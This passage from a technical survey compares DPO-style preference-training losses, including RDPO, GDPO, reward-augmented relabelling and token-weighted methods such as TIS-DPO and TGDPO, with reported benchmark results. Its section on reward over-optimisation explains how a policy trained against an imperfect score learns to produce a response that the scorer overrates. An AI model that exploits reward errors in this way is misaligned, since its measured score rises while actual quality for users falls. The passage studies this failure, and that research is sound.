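π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β + s(x, y)/β₁) / Z(x)

Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss above, with c = β/β₁. A smaller β₁ means placing more trust in the scores.

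This objective counts the reward twice. If the scores equal the hidden reward, the best policy is the one RLHF would reach with a smaller KL coefficient, ββ₁/(β + β₁). At the paper's main setting, β = β₁ = 0.1, this coefficient is 0.05. RDPO therefore allows more drift from the reference policy than DPO at the same β, which affects any comparison between them.

The required margin also barely changes training on close pairs. With c = 1, the σ factor on the pair with a gap of 0.1 starts at 0.52, compared with 0.50 under DPO, and shrinks in much the same way. Strong preferences get more training, but the loss still pushes near ties apart without limit.

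A badly chosen margin can greatly reduce the win rate when the reward gaps in the data are small. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO, which requires the same margin from every pair. On data with small reward gaps, lowering the margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On data with large gaps, the same change lowered it only slightly, from 31.5% to 30.2%.

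Their own method, ξ-DPO, still uses one margin for the whole dataset, and takes it from the model's own probabilities rather than from outside scores. Let A and B be the average negative log-probability per token of the chosen and the rejected response. The loss is

L = LeakyReLU(ξ − (B − A)/(A + B))²

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so a pair that has passed the margin almost stops affecting training. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. Before training, Fan and colleagues set ξ at a high percentile of the ratios. They used the 95th percentile if a strong reward model had ranked the responses and the 99.9th if a weaker one had. On one Llama-3 dataset this gave ξ = 0.35, so B has to reach about 2.1 times A.

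On that dataset, ξ-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 55.6% for SimPO and 51.9% for DPO. Without LeakyReLU, the loss pulled pairs back to the margin after they had passed it, and the win rate was 21.7%, lower than the 24.0% before preference training. Holding every pair at a single target evidently works badly, but the result doesn't rule out giving each pair its own target.

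### Soft labels

A score can also replace the yes-or-no label with a probability p̂ that the chosen response is better. With scores from a reward model, p̂ = σ(Δ). The obvious way to use it is to let the error rate in conservative DPO vary from pair to pair:

L = −p̂ log σ(u) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−u)

This loss is lowest at u = Δ, exactly the reward gap.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, GDPO. It replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric mean of both. The chosen side becomes π(y⁺)^p̂ · π(y⁻)^(1 − p̂), and the rejected side swaps the exponents. Taking logarithms turns the exponents into multipliers, and the loss simplifies to

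L = −log σ((2p̂ − 1)u)

The multiplier is 0.05 for the pair with a gap of 0.1 and 0.96 for the pair with a gap of 4, so GDPO trains much harder on the clear preference than on the near tie. However, it has no point at which it stops pushing on a pair. A pair with a small multiplier behaves like a DPO pair with a very small β, so the push on it is weak but fades slowly.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. To compute p̂, the researchers had a larger PaLM 2 model choose between the two responses and averaged its probabilities over both orders of presentation. In the standard datasets, most soft labels lay between 0.95 and 1, where GDPO hardly differs from DPO. The researchers therefore built closer pairs by matching each original winner with a response from the larger model. The table shows how often the same larger model, as judge, preferred the trained model's output to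 GPT-4's.

| Dataset | DPO | Conservative DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Harmless dialogue | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Everyday plans | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Everyday plans, labels below 0.8 only | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |

Conservative DPO did worst, which is odd because it was the only one of the three with the right target. Yet it had the best average accuracy at predicting preferences on pairs from several sources, whereas DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar pairs to 61.6% when one response came from GPT-4.

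The paper's explanation is that predicting preferences and writing good text are different goals. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, much of the training data came from a low-reward region. Conservative DPO learned the rewards accurately, but its most likely action stayed in that region, because the resulting policy multiplies the data distribution by the exponential of the reward. The language models always chose the most likely token, so a modest change in probabilities might not have changed their output.

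Conservative DPO may have lost simply because it stayed too close to the reference policy. With the same accurate rewards, a smaller β would have moved the policy further, but the main comparison of β values covers only DPO and GDPO. The best β on the planning data was 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for GDPO, so the best value depends on the loss.

### Matching the gap directly

Regression treats the reward gap as a number to reproduce:

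L = ½(Δ − u)²

Reward-model distillation, also called Distilled DPO, applies this loss to fixed pairs that a reward model has scored. REBEL uses the same squared error in online training, with the latest model replacing the reference policy. NVIDIA's Reward-aware Preference Optimisation (RPO) converts Δ and u into preference probabilities, σ(Δ) and σ(u), and minimises the KL divergence between them. If the divergence is measured from the score's probability to the model's, RPO's loss differs only by a constant from that of conservative DPO with soft labels.

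The table compares the losses on the two example pairs, with c = 1. Each number multiplies the gradient, and a negative number means that training narrows the margin.

| Loss | Gap 0.1, u = 0 | Gap 0.1, u = 2 | Gap 4, u = 0 | Gap 4, u = 2 | Push stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 | never |
| Required margin | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.88 | never |
| Conservative DPO, soft label | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.48 | 0.10 | u = Δ |
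| GDPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.12 | never |
| Squared error | 0.10 | −1.90 | 4.00 | 2.00 | u = Δ |

The squared error is most sensitive to large gaps, so a few badly overestimated scores could dominate a batch. The two probability-based losses cap the factor at 1.

Viano and colleagues also propose a combination, ML-RDPO, which adds the squared error to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(u) + (Δ − u)²/(2V)

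V is the assumed variance of the noise in the gap. The loss follows from maximum likelihood if that noise is Gaussian and independent of the label. Because the two terms are separate, the loss for a pair without a rating can omit the second one. ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral-7B when only half of UltraFeedback had ratings.

The main experiment used GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback and three starting models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two and RPO in one. DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only preference labels, never came first, and neither did Distilled DPO, which uses only ratings.

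It is hard to say how much of this comes from the ratings. If the ratings are accurate, RDPO at β = 0.1 corresponds to RLHF with a coefficient of 0.05, so DPO at β = 0.05 would have been a fairer baseline than DPO at β = 0.1.

ML-RDPO's advantage over Distilled DPO probably comes more from differences in optimisation than from the labels. At the chosen V = 0.01, the combined loss is lowest at u = Δ + 0.01 · σ(−u), which is less than 0.01 above the rating gap Δ. The label therefore hardly affects the target, and the two methods have nearly the same target margin for any one pair. But Viano and colleagues lowered Distilled DPO's learning rate to a tenth of ML-RDPO's to get good results from it.

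MaPPO, another baseline in the comparison, multiplies β by the reward gap, but only for the rejected response. When the two responses have nearly equal rewards, training is therefore close to supervised training on the chosen response. The method resembles DPO-Shift with a separate coefficient for each pair.

### Putting the target score in the prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, change the data but not the loss. They add a target score g to the prompt and give a response with score r the reward −(g − r)², so a response counts as better the closer its score is to the target.

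Take one prompt with response A, which scored 9, and response B, which scored 8. The original dataset has one pair, with A chosen. Relabelling produces two:

| Target in the prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | B | 0 and −1 |
| 8 | B | A | 0 and −1 |

DPO then trains on both. When the trained model is in use, the prompt always asks for a score of 10.

If the model ignored the target, the two new pairs would push u in opposite directions. Their combined loss, −log σ(u) − log σ(−u), would be lowest at u = 0, where A and B keep their original relative probability. The model can lower the loss further only by making its response depend on the target. It therefore learns what separates A from B without learning to avoid B for every target, and B remains an example of a good answer.

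Absolute scores also help when the winner of a pair is itself a poor response. Suppose three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the dataset contains two pairs, 9 over 0 and 1 over 0. Plain DPO doesn't train the model to prefer the first winner to the second. When the prompt includes a target score, the second winner becomes an example of a response that scores 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained five models on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings as targets. The last model in the table had already gone through preference training on UltraFeedback with another method, SPPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

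| Model | AlpacaEval 2, before | DPO | Relabelled | Arena-Hard, before | DPO | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.7 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B after SPPO | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 49.0 |

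On AlpacaEval 2, relabelling beat DPO by 7 to 10 points for the four models that DPO barely helped or made worse, and by 2.5 points for Llama-3.1. Some models gave longer answers than with DPO, by 38% for Mistral and 65% for the SPPO model, but Qwen's win rate rose by almost ten points with no change in length. The average across six academic benchmarks changed by only −0.3 to +0.9 points relative to DPO.

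Relabelling doubles the number of pairs, so Zhang and colleagues also tested relabelling only half of the dataset, which kept the number of pairs unchanged. Qwen still reached 29.6%. Gemma-2-9B-It reached 53.1%, only 2.4 points above plain DPO, so much of its gain depended on the larger dataset.

Log-probabilities on held-out UltraFeedback pairs directly support the claim about good rejected responses. Plain DPO greatly lowered Qwen's log-probability for rejected responses that had scored 5 or more, while relabelling left it only slightly below its starting value. The effect on answer quality looks smaller. With all the relabelled pairs, the win rate was 31.2%. It fell to 29.4% when Zhang and colleagues left out the pairs whose target came from a high-scoring rejected response, and rose to 31.8% when they instead left out those from low-scoring ones.

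The target score affects the trained model's win rate, but part of the improvement over DPO does not depend on it. Asking the relabelled Qwen model for a score of 8 instead of 10 lowered its win rate to 28.7%, and asking for 6 lowered it to 25.6%, which is still above the ordinary DPO model's 21.5%. Giving that DPO model the prompt that asks for a 10 raised its win rate to 24.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also took the Qwen model they had trained with plain DPO, computed its implicit reward for every response, and used those rewards as the targets for a fresh run. Surprisingly, the win rate was 32.6%, slightly better than with GPT-4's ratings. These targets contain only information already in the binary labels and the two models, so for Qwen the benefit can't come mainly from the extra information in the ratings. Training on both orders of each pair, under different prompts, seems to make better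 use of the labels themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also implemented RPO, which scored 20.3% with Qwen and 43.1% with Gemma-2-9B-It, in both cases below the model before preference training. But in the comparison by Viano and colleagues, RPO had the best AlpacaEval result with Llama-3.1-8B. Neither group developed RPO, and these methods seem so sensitive to tuning that one implementation is weak evidence about the loss.

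### What a score can add to a label

Preference labels measure large reward gaps inefficiently. Raters pick the worse response 1.8% of the time when the gap is 4 and 0.7% of the time when it is 5. Telling these gaps apart takes many comparisons, but one accurate rating is enough. Viano and colleagues prove bounds in which the number of labelled pairs DPO needs grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, but only polynomially when accurate rating gaps are available.

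The paper also proves that inaccurate ratings need not make RDPO worse than DPO in terms of these bounds. The guarantee requires setting β₁ according to the error in the ratings. That error is unknown in practice, so users have to tune β₁.

Where the score comes from a trained reward model, the comparison between RLHF and DPO is relevant, because a reward model learns from the same kind of labels. Shi and colleagues show that a policy has a harder job than a reward model. A reward model only has to score the finished response. A policy has to choose each token, and the value of a token depends on everything the reference policy might write after it. For a token that doesn't end the response, the quantity to learn is

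q(yₜ) = β log E[exp(q(yₜ₊₁)/β)]

where the average is over the next token from the reference policy. At the final token, q is the reward of the whole response. Even a very simple reward can produce a complicated q.

They demonstrate the disadvantage with a task in which the response has two tokens and only k of d features affect the reward of the first. From n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n once n is large. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d. The proof fits the reward model with an estimator that limits the number of active features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do. With a penalty that is practical to compute, the proven bound for the reward model is weaker, √(k log d / n).

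RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy is too limited to represent the truth, and worse when only the reward model is too limited (see the first section). When both are limited, the result depends on which method learned the better reward. If the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

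Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, treating a public harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model or both were weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data became scarcer.

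The same reasoning should apply to scores inside a DPO loss. They help if the reward model has learned something that the policy would not get from the labels, either because the reward model saw more data or because ranking responses is easier than writing them. A small or poorly trained reward model can pass its mistakes on to a policy that could have fitted the labels directly. Even with regression on the gap, a weak policy may be unable to match all the gaps at once.

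### When the label and the score disagree

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to score the responses in five public preference datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A second reward model gave broadly similar results. In the fifth dataset, which consists of programming tasks, the chosen response scored higher more often, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to recognise.

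When a label and a reward score disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose labels and scores are each wrong on 15% of pairs, independently. They would disagree on 25.5% of pairs, and the label would be wrong in half of those. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree would cut the share of wrong labels from 15% to about 3%, but it would also discard many correct labels.

A label and a reward score can also disagree without either being wrong. If every pair had a true reward gap of 1.1, Bradley–Terry raters would pick the lower-reward response a quarter of the time. HelpSteer contains many pairs with nearly equal scores, and disagreement on those pairs mostly means that the responses are close in quality. Labels and scores may also share errors. If both favour longer answers, for example, the pairs on which they agree will include many shared mistakes.

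Djuhera and colleagues used the scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix. Their first version kept pairs with a good prompt and a chosen response that scored above both the rejected one and a set minimum. It had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO. Across 14 benchmarks, it raised the average score of a Llama-3.1-8B model from 53.96 to 54.16 and that of a Qwen-2.5-7B model from 59.56 to 60.48. Performance on instruction following and coding fell slightly.

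Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs raised the averages to 56.04 and 62.05. Changing the mix of tasks in this way improved Llama's average far more than the first round of filtering did. Filtering pairs by agreement with a reward model is useful, but it can't make up for removing the wrong kinds of task.

The losses behave differently when the label and the scores disagree. Suppose the label favours A and the scores favour B by 1, so Δ = −1. Regression then has the target u = −1, which trains the model towards B. RDPO with β = β₁ = 0.1 still pushes the model towards A, but with an initial factor of 0.27 instead of 0.50. At β₁ = 1/40 the factor is 0.02, and the pair has almost no effect. Relabelling with target scores uses only the scores, because they determine which response matches which target.

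Viano and colleagues tested this by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs and training Llama-3.1-8B with RDPO. At β₁ = 1/40 the win rate dropped quickly as they swapped more pairs, while at β₁ = 1/10 it hardly changed. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result. A moderate c thus gives some protection against bad scores. Both tests kept the original labels intact, so they didn't measure the effect of wrong labels.

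Zhang and colleagues tested relabelling with a weak and a strong reward model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, and either PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) or ArmoRM (8 billion) picked the best and worst. Plain DPO scored about 42% with either. Adding the chosen response's score as the target, with the pairs only in their original order, raised this to 44.7% with PairRM and 48.7% with ArmoRM. Adding the reversed pairs as well raised the PairRM result to 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model rejects more good responses by mistake, so there is more to gain from learning from the rejected responses.

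A score that is right in general can also be wrong for a particular request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to the same task in different styles, then write a separate prompt to suit each response. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models identified the better-suited response in 70.0% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

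Reward models did better than the implicit rewards of DPO models in this test. The Tulu 3 reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B was right in 62.7% of comparisons, and the DPO model built on the same base was right in 55.4%. That fits the theory of Shi and colleagues, although the margin is modest and both models were often wrong. For pairs where taste matters, the rater's label may reflect something about the request that the score misses. Having people judge again a sample of the pairs where the label and the score disagree would show which to trust in a given dataset.

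### Over-optimising an imperfect score

Errors in a score matter more when training relies on it more. In the same benchmark, no reward model picked the right response out of four more than 49.3% of the time. With more candidates to choose from, a reward model has more chances to overrate one.

Training a policy against the score has a similar effect. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with these invented values:

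| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed but overrated | 0.001 | −2 | 3 |

The formula for the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. The results at three values of β are:

| β | Probability of the flawed response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
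| Before training | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.879 | 2.75 | −1.64 |

The average score improves at every step, but the true reward improves at first and then collapses. This pattern, called reward over-optimisation, occurs because the policy learns to produce the one response that the reward model scores incorrectly. The reward model scores 99.9% of the reference policy's responses correctly, so a test on ordinary samples would probably not reveal the problem.

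Offline methods have some protection against reward model errors because they use scores only for responses already in the dataset, so a flawed response outside it can't receive a high score. That response can still gain probability by accident, as in likelihood displacement, and no new score will then correct it. RLHF and REBEL score what the current model writes, so they catch bad responses that the reward model recognises but also reward those it overrates.

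Researchers also use the term over-optimisation for DPO itself, when the implicit reward gap keeps growing on the training pairs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that GDPO slows this growth. Slowing it addresses overconfidence in a label, but would not help if the soft label came from a reward model that scored the wrong response higher.

A larger β or earlier stopping limits the damage from inaccurate scores, but also how much the model can learn from accurate ones. In the example, β = 1 gives a better policy than either the reference or β = 0.5. Choosing β requires a measure of the true reward, such as human judgements or checkable answers, because the smallest β would always give the highest average score.

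## Token credit, and weights taken from a judge or reward model

A reward score rates a whole response, but a response can fail because of a single token. Suppose a shop sold 48 pens on Monday and 27 on Tuesday, and a model asked for the total writes "48 + 37 = 85". The 37 is wrong, but 85 is the correct sum of 48 and 37. If this is the rejected response, DPO pushes down the probability of 37 and, equally, the probability of 85 after "48 + 37 =". Token credit is each token's share of the failure, and token weights are meant to match the push on each token to that share.

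### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In the standard reinforcement learning setup for assigning credit to tokens, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the state. A reward can follow any action. RLHF usually gives the reward model's score at the last token, though some versions of PPO use a separate reward for each token. The original DPO derivation treats the whole response as one action.

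Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again, one token at a time. The derivation uses the value of a state s,

V(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)]

where R is the total reward still to come and the average is over continuations written by the reference policy. If s′ is the state after token yₜ, the optimal policy satisfies

β log(π_opt(yₜ | s) / π_ref(yₜ | s)) = r(s, yₜ) + V(s′) − V(s)

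The left side is the token's implicit reward. It is positive if the token's own reward plus the value after it exceeds the value before it. When the implicit rewards are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels too, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

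In the pen example, suppose that a wrong answer receives a reward of −1 at the last token, and that β = 1. Suppose also that after "48 +" the reference policy writes 27 with probability 0.9 and 37 with probability 0.1, and then always adds correctly. The value is −0.07 before the operand and −1 after a 37. The implicit reward of 37 is therefore −0.93, and those of "=" and 85 are zero. The optimal policy writes the wrong operand less often but doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens that follow it, even though the penalty comes at the last token.

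The split depends on what else the reference policy might have written. If it still reached the right answer a fifth of the time after a false 37, 37 would get −0.65 and 85 would get −0.30, because writing 85 would then be a missed chance to recover.

Real training has a limited number of pairs, and only other pairs, such as one in which 85 is the right answer to 48 + 37, can undo the unfair push against 85. Rafailov and colleagues looked at how well this works in a Pythia-2.8B model trained on Reddit summaries with DPO. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level position" to "management position". The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative example, and an easier one than the pen sum because no later words follow logically from the false ones.

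The same model wrote better summaries with beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses at each step to find a more likely complete one. Five beams improved win rates by 10–15%, but more beams produced much longer and worse summaries. The implicit rewards evidently contain useful information, but also errors that a wide enough search will exploit.

### What a token weight could measure

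A token weight could reflect how much the token caused the verdict, how sensitive the output is to it, or how much harm penalising it would do. In the pen example, these give different answers:

| Token | Did it cause the wrong answer? | Would replacing it change the answer? | Would penalising it discourage a correct step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | no | yes | yes |
| + | no | yes | yes |
| 37 | yes | yes | no |
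| 85 | it passed on the error | yes | yes |

Gradient-based weights estimate sensitivity, which does not distinguish a wrong operand from a correct plus sign, because replacing either would change the result.

The last row is the hardest to handle. A checker that sees only the final answer marks 85 as wrong and would accept 75. But changing 85 to 75 would make the response read "48 + 37 = 75", which has two mistakes instead of one. Concentrating the weight on the wrong final answer would train the model to make this change. To fix the mistake without damaging the model's arithmetic, the weight should be high on 37 and low on 85.

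### Credit is not unique

The last three tokens of the wrong sum are 37, "=" and 85. One set of token rewards, (0, 0, −1), penalises the wrong answer, 85. Another, (−1, 0, 0), penalises the false operand, 37. Both add up to −1, so comparing whole responses cannot distinguish them.

The two sets are also equivalent in a stronger sense. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and changes each token's reward to

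r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Give the four states before, between and after the three tokens the potentials 0, −1, −1 and 0. The rewards (0, 0, −1) then become:

- for 37: 0 + (−1) − 0 = −1
- for "=": 0 + (−1) − (−1) = 0
- for 85: −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0

With unequal weights, the potentials no longer cancel. If the weights are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the first set of rewards totals −0.5 and the second totals −2. The weighted loss therefore depends on which set of rewards is used, and the preference data can't determine that. Every weighting scheme needs an added assumption, such as that a judge's attention shows where the fault is.

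*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) by convention uses the token log-ratios of a particular trained model as token credit. It acknowledges that shaping makes token rewards non-unique, and uses the log-ratio because anyone with the same two models would get the same values. This makes the credit reproducible, but it could still be wrong.

Token weights also complicate the DPO derivation, which relies on the partition function cancelling between the two responses. If β differs between tokens, each position has its own partition function, and the two responses pass through different states once they diverge. The partition functions then generally don't cancel, so Zhao and colleagues describe their weighted loss as an approximation.

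TDPO (Token-level Direct Preference Optimization) works at the token level but gives every token's log-ratio a weight of 1. It starts from the same decision process and adds two drift terms to the DPO loss, one for each response. Each term is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the trained model and the reference policy, summed over the positions in the response. The loss therefore accounts for changes across the whole vocabulary.

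TDPO's results have been modest. In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that TDPO had win rates of 51.1% to 53.2% against DPO in four comparisons. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that TDPO did much worse than DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.7%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. However, they tried only two values of β for TDPO and could not explain the result.

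### TIS-DPO: weights from two contrasting models

In TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling for DPO), Liu and colleagues begin with an ideal dataset in which equal token weights would be correct. In this dataset, the next token has the same expected reward at every position of a chosen response, and a lower but also constant expected reward at every position of a rejected response.

In real data, token rewards vary a lot within a response, which can hide the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose both responses have n tokens, the chosen response's expected average token reward is higher by g, and each token's reward lies within a range of width c. The chance that the chosen response has the lower average is then at most exp(−n · g²/c²). With n = 100 and g = 0.2, this bound is 2% for c = 1 and 37% for c = 2. It assumes that token rewards are independent, which they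 are not in real text.

The weighted loss follows from the ideal dataset in four steps:

1. Find the distribution D* that is closest to the real data D in KL divergence and has the required expected reward. The solution is D* = D/w, where w = k · exp(μ · r) and r is the token's reward. The constants k and μ depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens.
2. Imitate D* by importance sampling. An average over D* equals an average over D in which each token counts 1/w times, so the reward term in the token-level RLHF objective is multiplied by 1/w.
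3. Find the best policy for this objective. Dividing the reward by w has the same effect as multiplying β by w, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/(wβ)), where Q is the token's reward plus the value of the state after it.
4. Solve for Q and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies each token's log-ratio by w.

The loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(β[Σ w⁺ₜρ⁺ₜ − Σ w⁻ₜρ⁻ₜ] − η)

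where η is the difference between the two responses' drift terms, with each position multiplied by its token weight. Leaving η out made little difference in the experiments.

The derivation does not fully justify the loss. Step 3 treats w as fixed at each position, although w depends on which token appears there. Equal expected reward would also require a different μ in each context, but Liu and colleagues set μ to 1 for every chosen token and −1 for every rejected one. The ideal dataset is best seen as motivation for the weights.

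The token rewards are unknown, so TIS-DPO estimates them by comparing two models. One, π⁺, favours tokens typical of good responses, and the other, π⁻, favours tokens typical of bad ones. With k = 1, the weight is

wₜ = exp(μ · clip(log(π⁺(yₜ)/π⁻(yₜ)), −0.5, 1.5))

where clip replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. If π⁺ gives a token a probability of 0.3 and π⁻ gives it 0.1, its weight is 3 in a chosen response and one third in a rejected one. The limits keep chosen tokens' weights between 0.61 and 4.48 and rejected tokens' weights between 0.22 and 1.65.

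In the pen example, suppose π⁺ gives 37 a probability of 0.05 and π⁻ gives it 0.20. Clipping limits its weight to 1.65. Both models give 85 a high probability after 48 + 37, so its weight is about 1, the same as in DPO. The method therefore penalises the false operand more than DPO does, but it still penalises the correct arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the contrasting models. They instructed one model to be either a harmless or a harmful assistant, ran supervised training separately on the chosen and rejected responses, or ran DPO once on the original pairs and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The table shows results after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. "Safe" is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that Llama Guard, a classifier, classified as safe, and "win" is the win rate against DPO with GPT-4 as judge. KTO, a loss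 that scores responses individually, was the safest baseline.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, safe | LLaMA2-7B, win | Mistral-7B, safe | Mistral-7B, win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | – | 81.2 | – |
| KTO | 79.8 | 58.3 | 85.5 | 54.2 |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9 | 49.4 | 80.1 | 48.9 |
| TIS-DPO, supervised models | 89.6 | 66.7 | 93.6 | 66.7 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO models | 96.7 | 79.3 | 98.7 | 80.5 |

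The prompt-based version was no better than DPO. Its LLaMA2-7B results are also suspect, because all eight of its scores across two datasets, excluding win rates, are identical to TDPO's. It did better on pairs the model had written itself under the opposite instructions, with 68.3% safe responses compared with 49.8% for DPO.

The version of TIS-DPO that uses DPO-trained models needs three training runs instead of one. Giving plain DPO three passes over the data raised its safety score only to 79.8%, so extra computation does not explain the gain. TIS-DPO also outperformed DPO beyond safety data, scoring 7.3 on MT-Bench compared with 6.6 for DPO, with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

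As a control, Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B with random weights instead of the estimated ones. Only 21% of the resulting model's responses were safe, compared with 74.9% for equal weights and 96.7% for the estimated weights. Much of this drop in safety could be due to negative weights, which train the model against the labels. The random weights came from the range −0.5 to 1.5, so about a quarter would be negative if they were drawn uniformly, whereas the estimated weights are always positive. The result therefore may not show that wrong weights are generally much worse than equal ones.

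Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would be a fairer test, because it would change only which token gets which weight. It would also help separate token credit from another possible cause of the gains. TIS-DPO may push harder on the chosen response overall, much as an anchor term does, because chosen tokens can have weights up to 4.48 and rejected tokens only up to 1.65.

Some direct evidence shows that relevant words get higher weights. GPT-4 listed the words that made a response harmless, and those words had DPO-based weights at the 88th percentile of their response, on average. The average was the 78th percentile with weights from the supervised models and the 69th with weights from the opposite prompts. But the weights also rose with position in long responses, both chosen and rejected, which suggests that they partly measure something other than credit. Multiplying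 the weights by a factor that shrank by 0.5% per token raised the safety score from 96.7% to 97.9%.

### TGDPO: weights from an earlier DPO run

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use a simpler weight. They first train a model with DPO and compute its implicit reward r̂ for each token. A second run, starting again from the original model, uses the weights

chosen: wₜ = 1 + α · r̂ₜ

rejected: wₜ = 1 − α · r̂ₜ

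A chosen token that the first run made more likely gets a larger weight, and so does a rejected token that it made less likely. α must be small enough to keep the weights positive. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a poor token in a chosen response will gradually become less likely. The weight alone can't cause this, because a positive weight below 1 only reduces how strongly training raises the token's likelihood.

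They also prove that dropping the leftover partition functions doesn't change which policy is best for a single pair, since σ is increasing. Across a dataset, though, the leftover terms differ between pairs and act like separate target margins, so dropping them changes how much each pair contributes to training.

The models trained on their own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a reward model (either ArmoRM or PairRM). The table shows win rates without length control.

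| Model and reward model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 35.8 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 30.7 |

TGDPO won every comparison in the table, usually by 2 to 4 points. *Se-DPO* lists the same scores as this table for both methods, so its table is not an independent replication.

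TGDPO also degraded less than DPO when training continued until the loss stopped falling. In the PairRM setting, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 30.7%, about where the model had started, while TGDPO's was still 43.9%. This stability may be as useful as the higher win rate, because it reduces the need to search for the right stopping point.

It is less clear how much the weights contribute. The main Llama-3-8B run used α = 0.5 and rewards from a DPO model with β = 0.01. By the formula, a rejected token with a log-ratio of −2 would have a weight of 1.01, almost the same as in plain DPO. Yet changing α clearly affected how fast the loss fell, so either the log-ratios were very large or the code scaled the rewards differently.

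### Weights from a judge's attention

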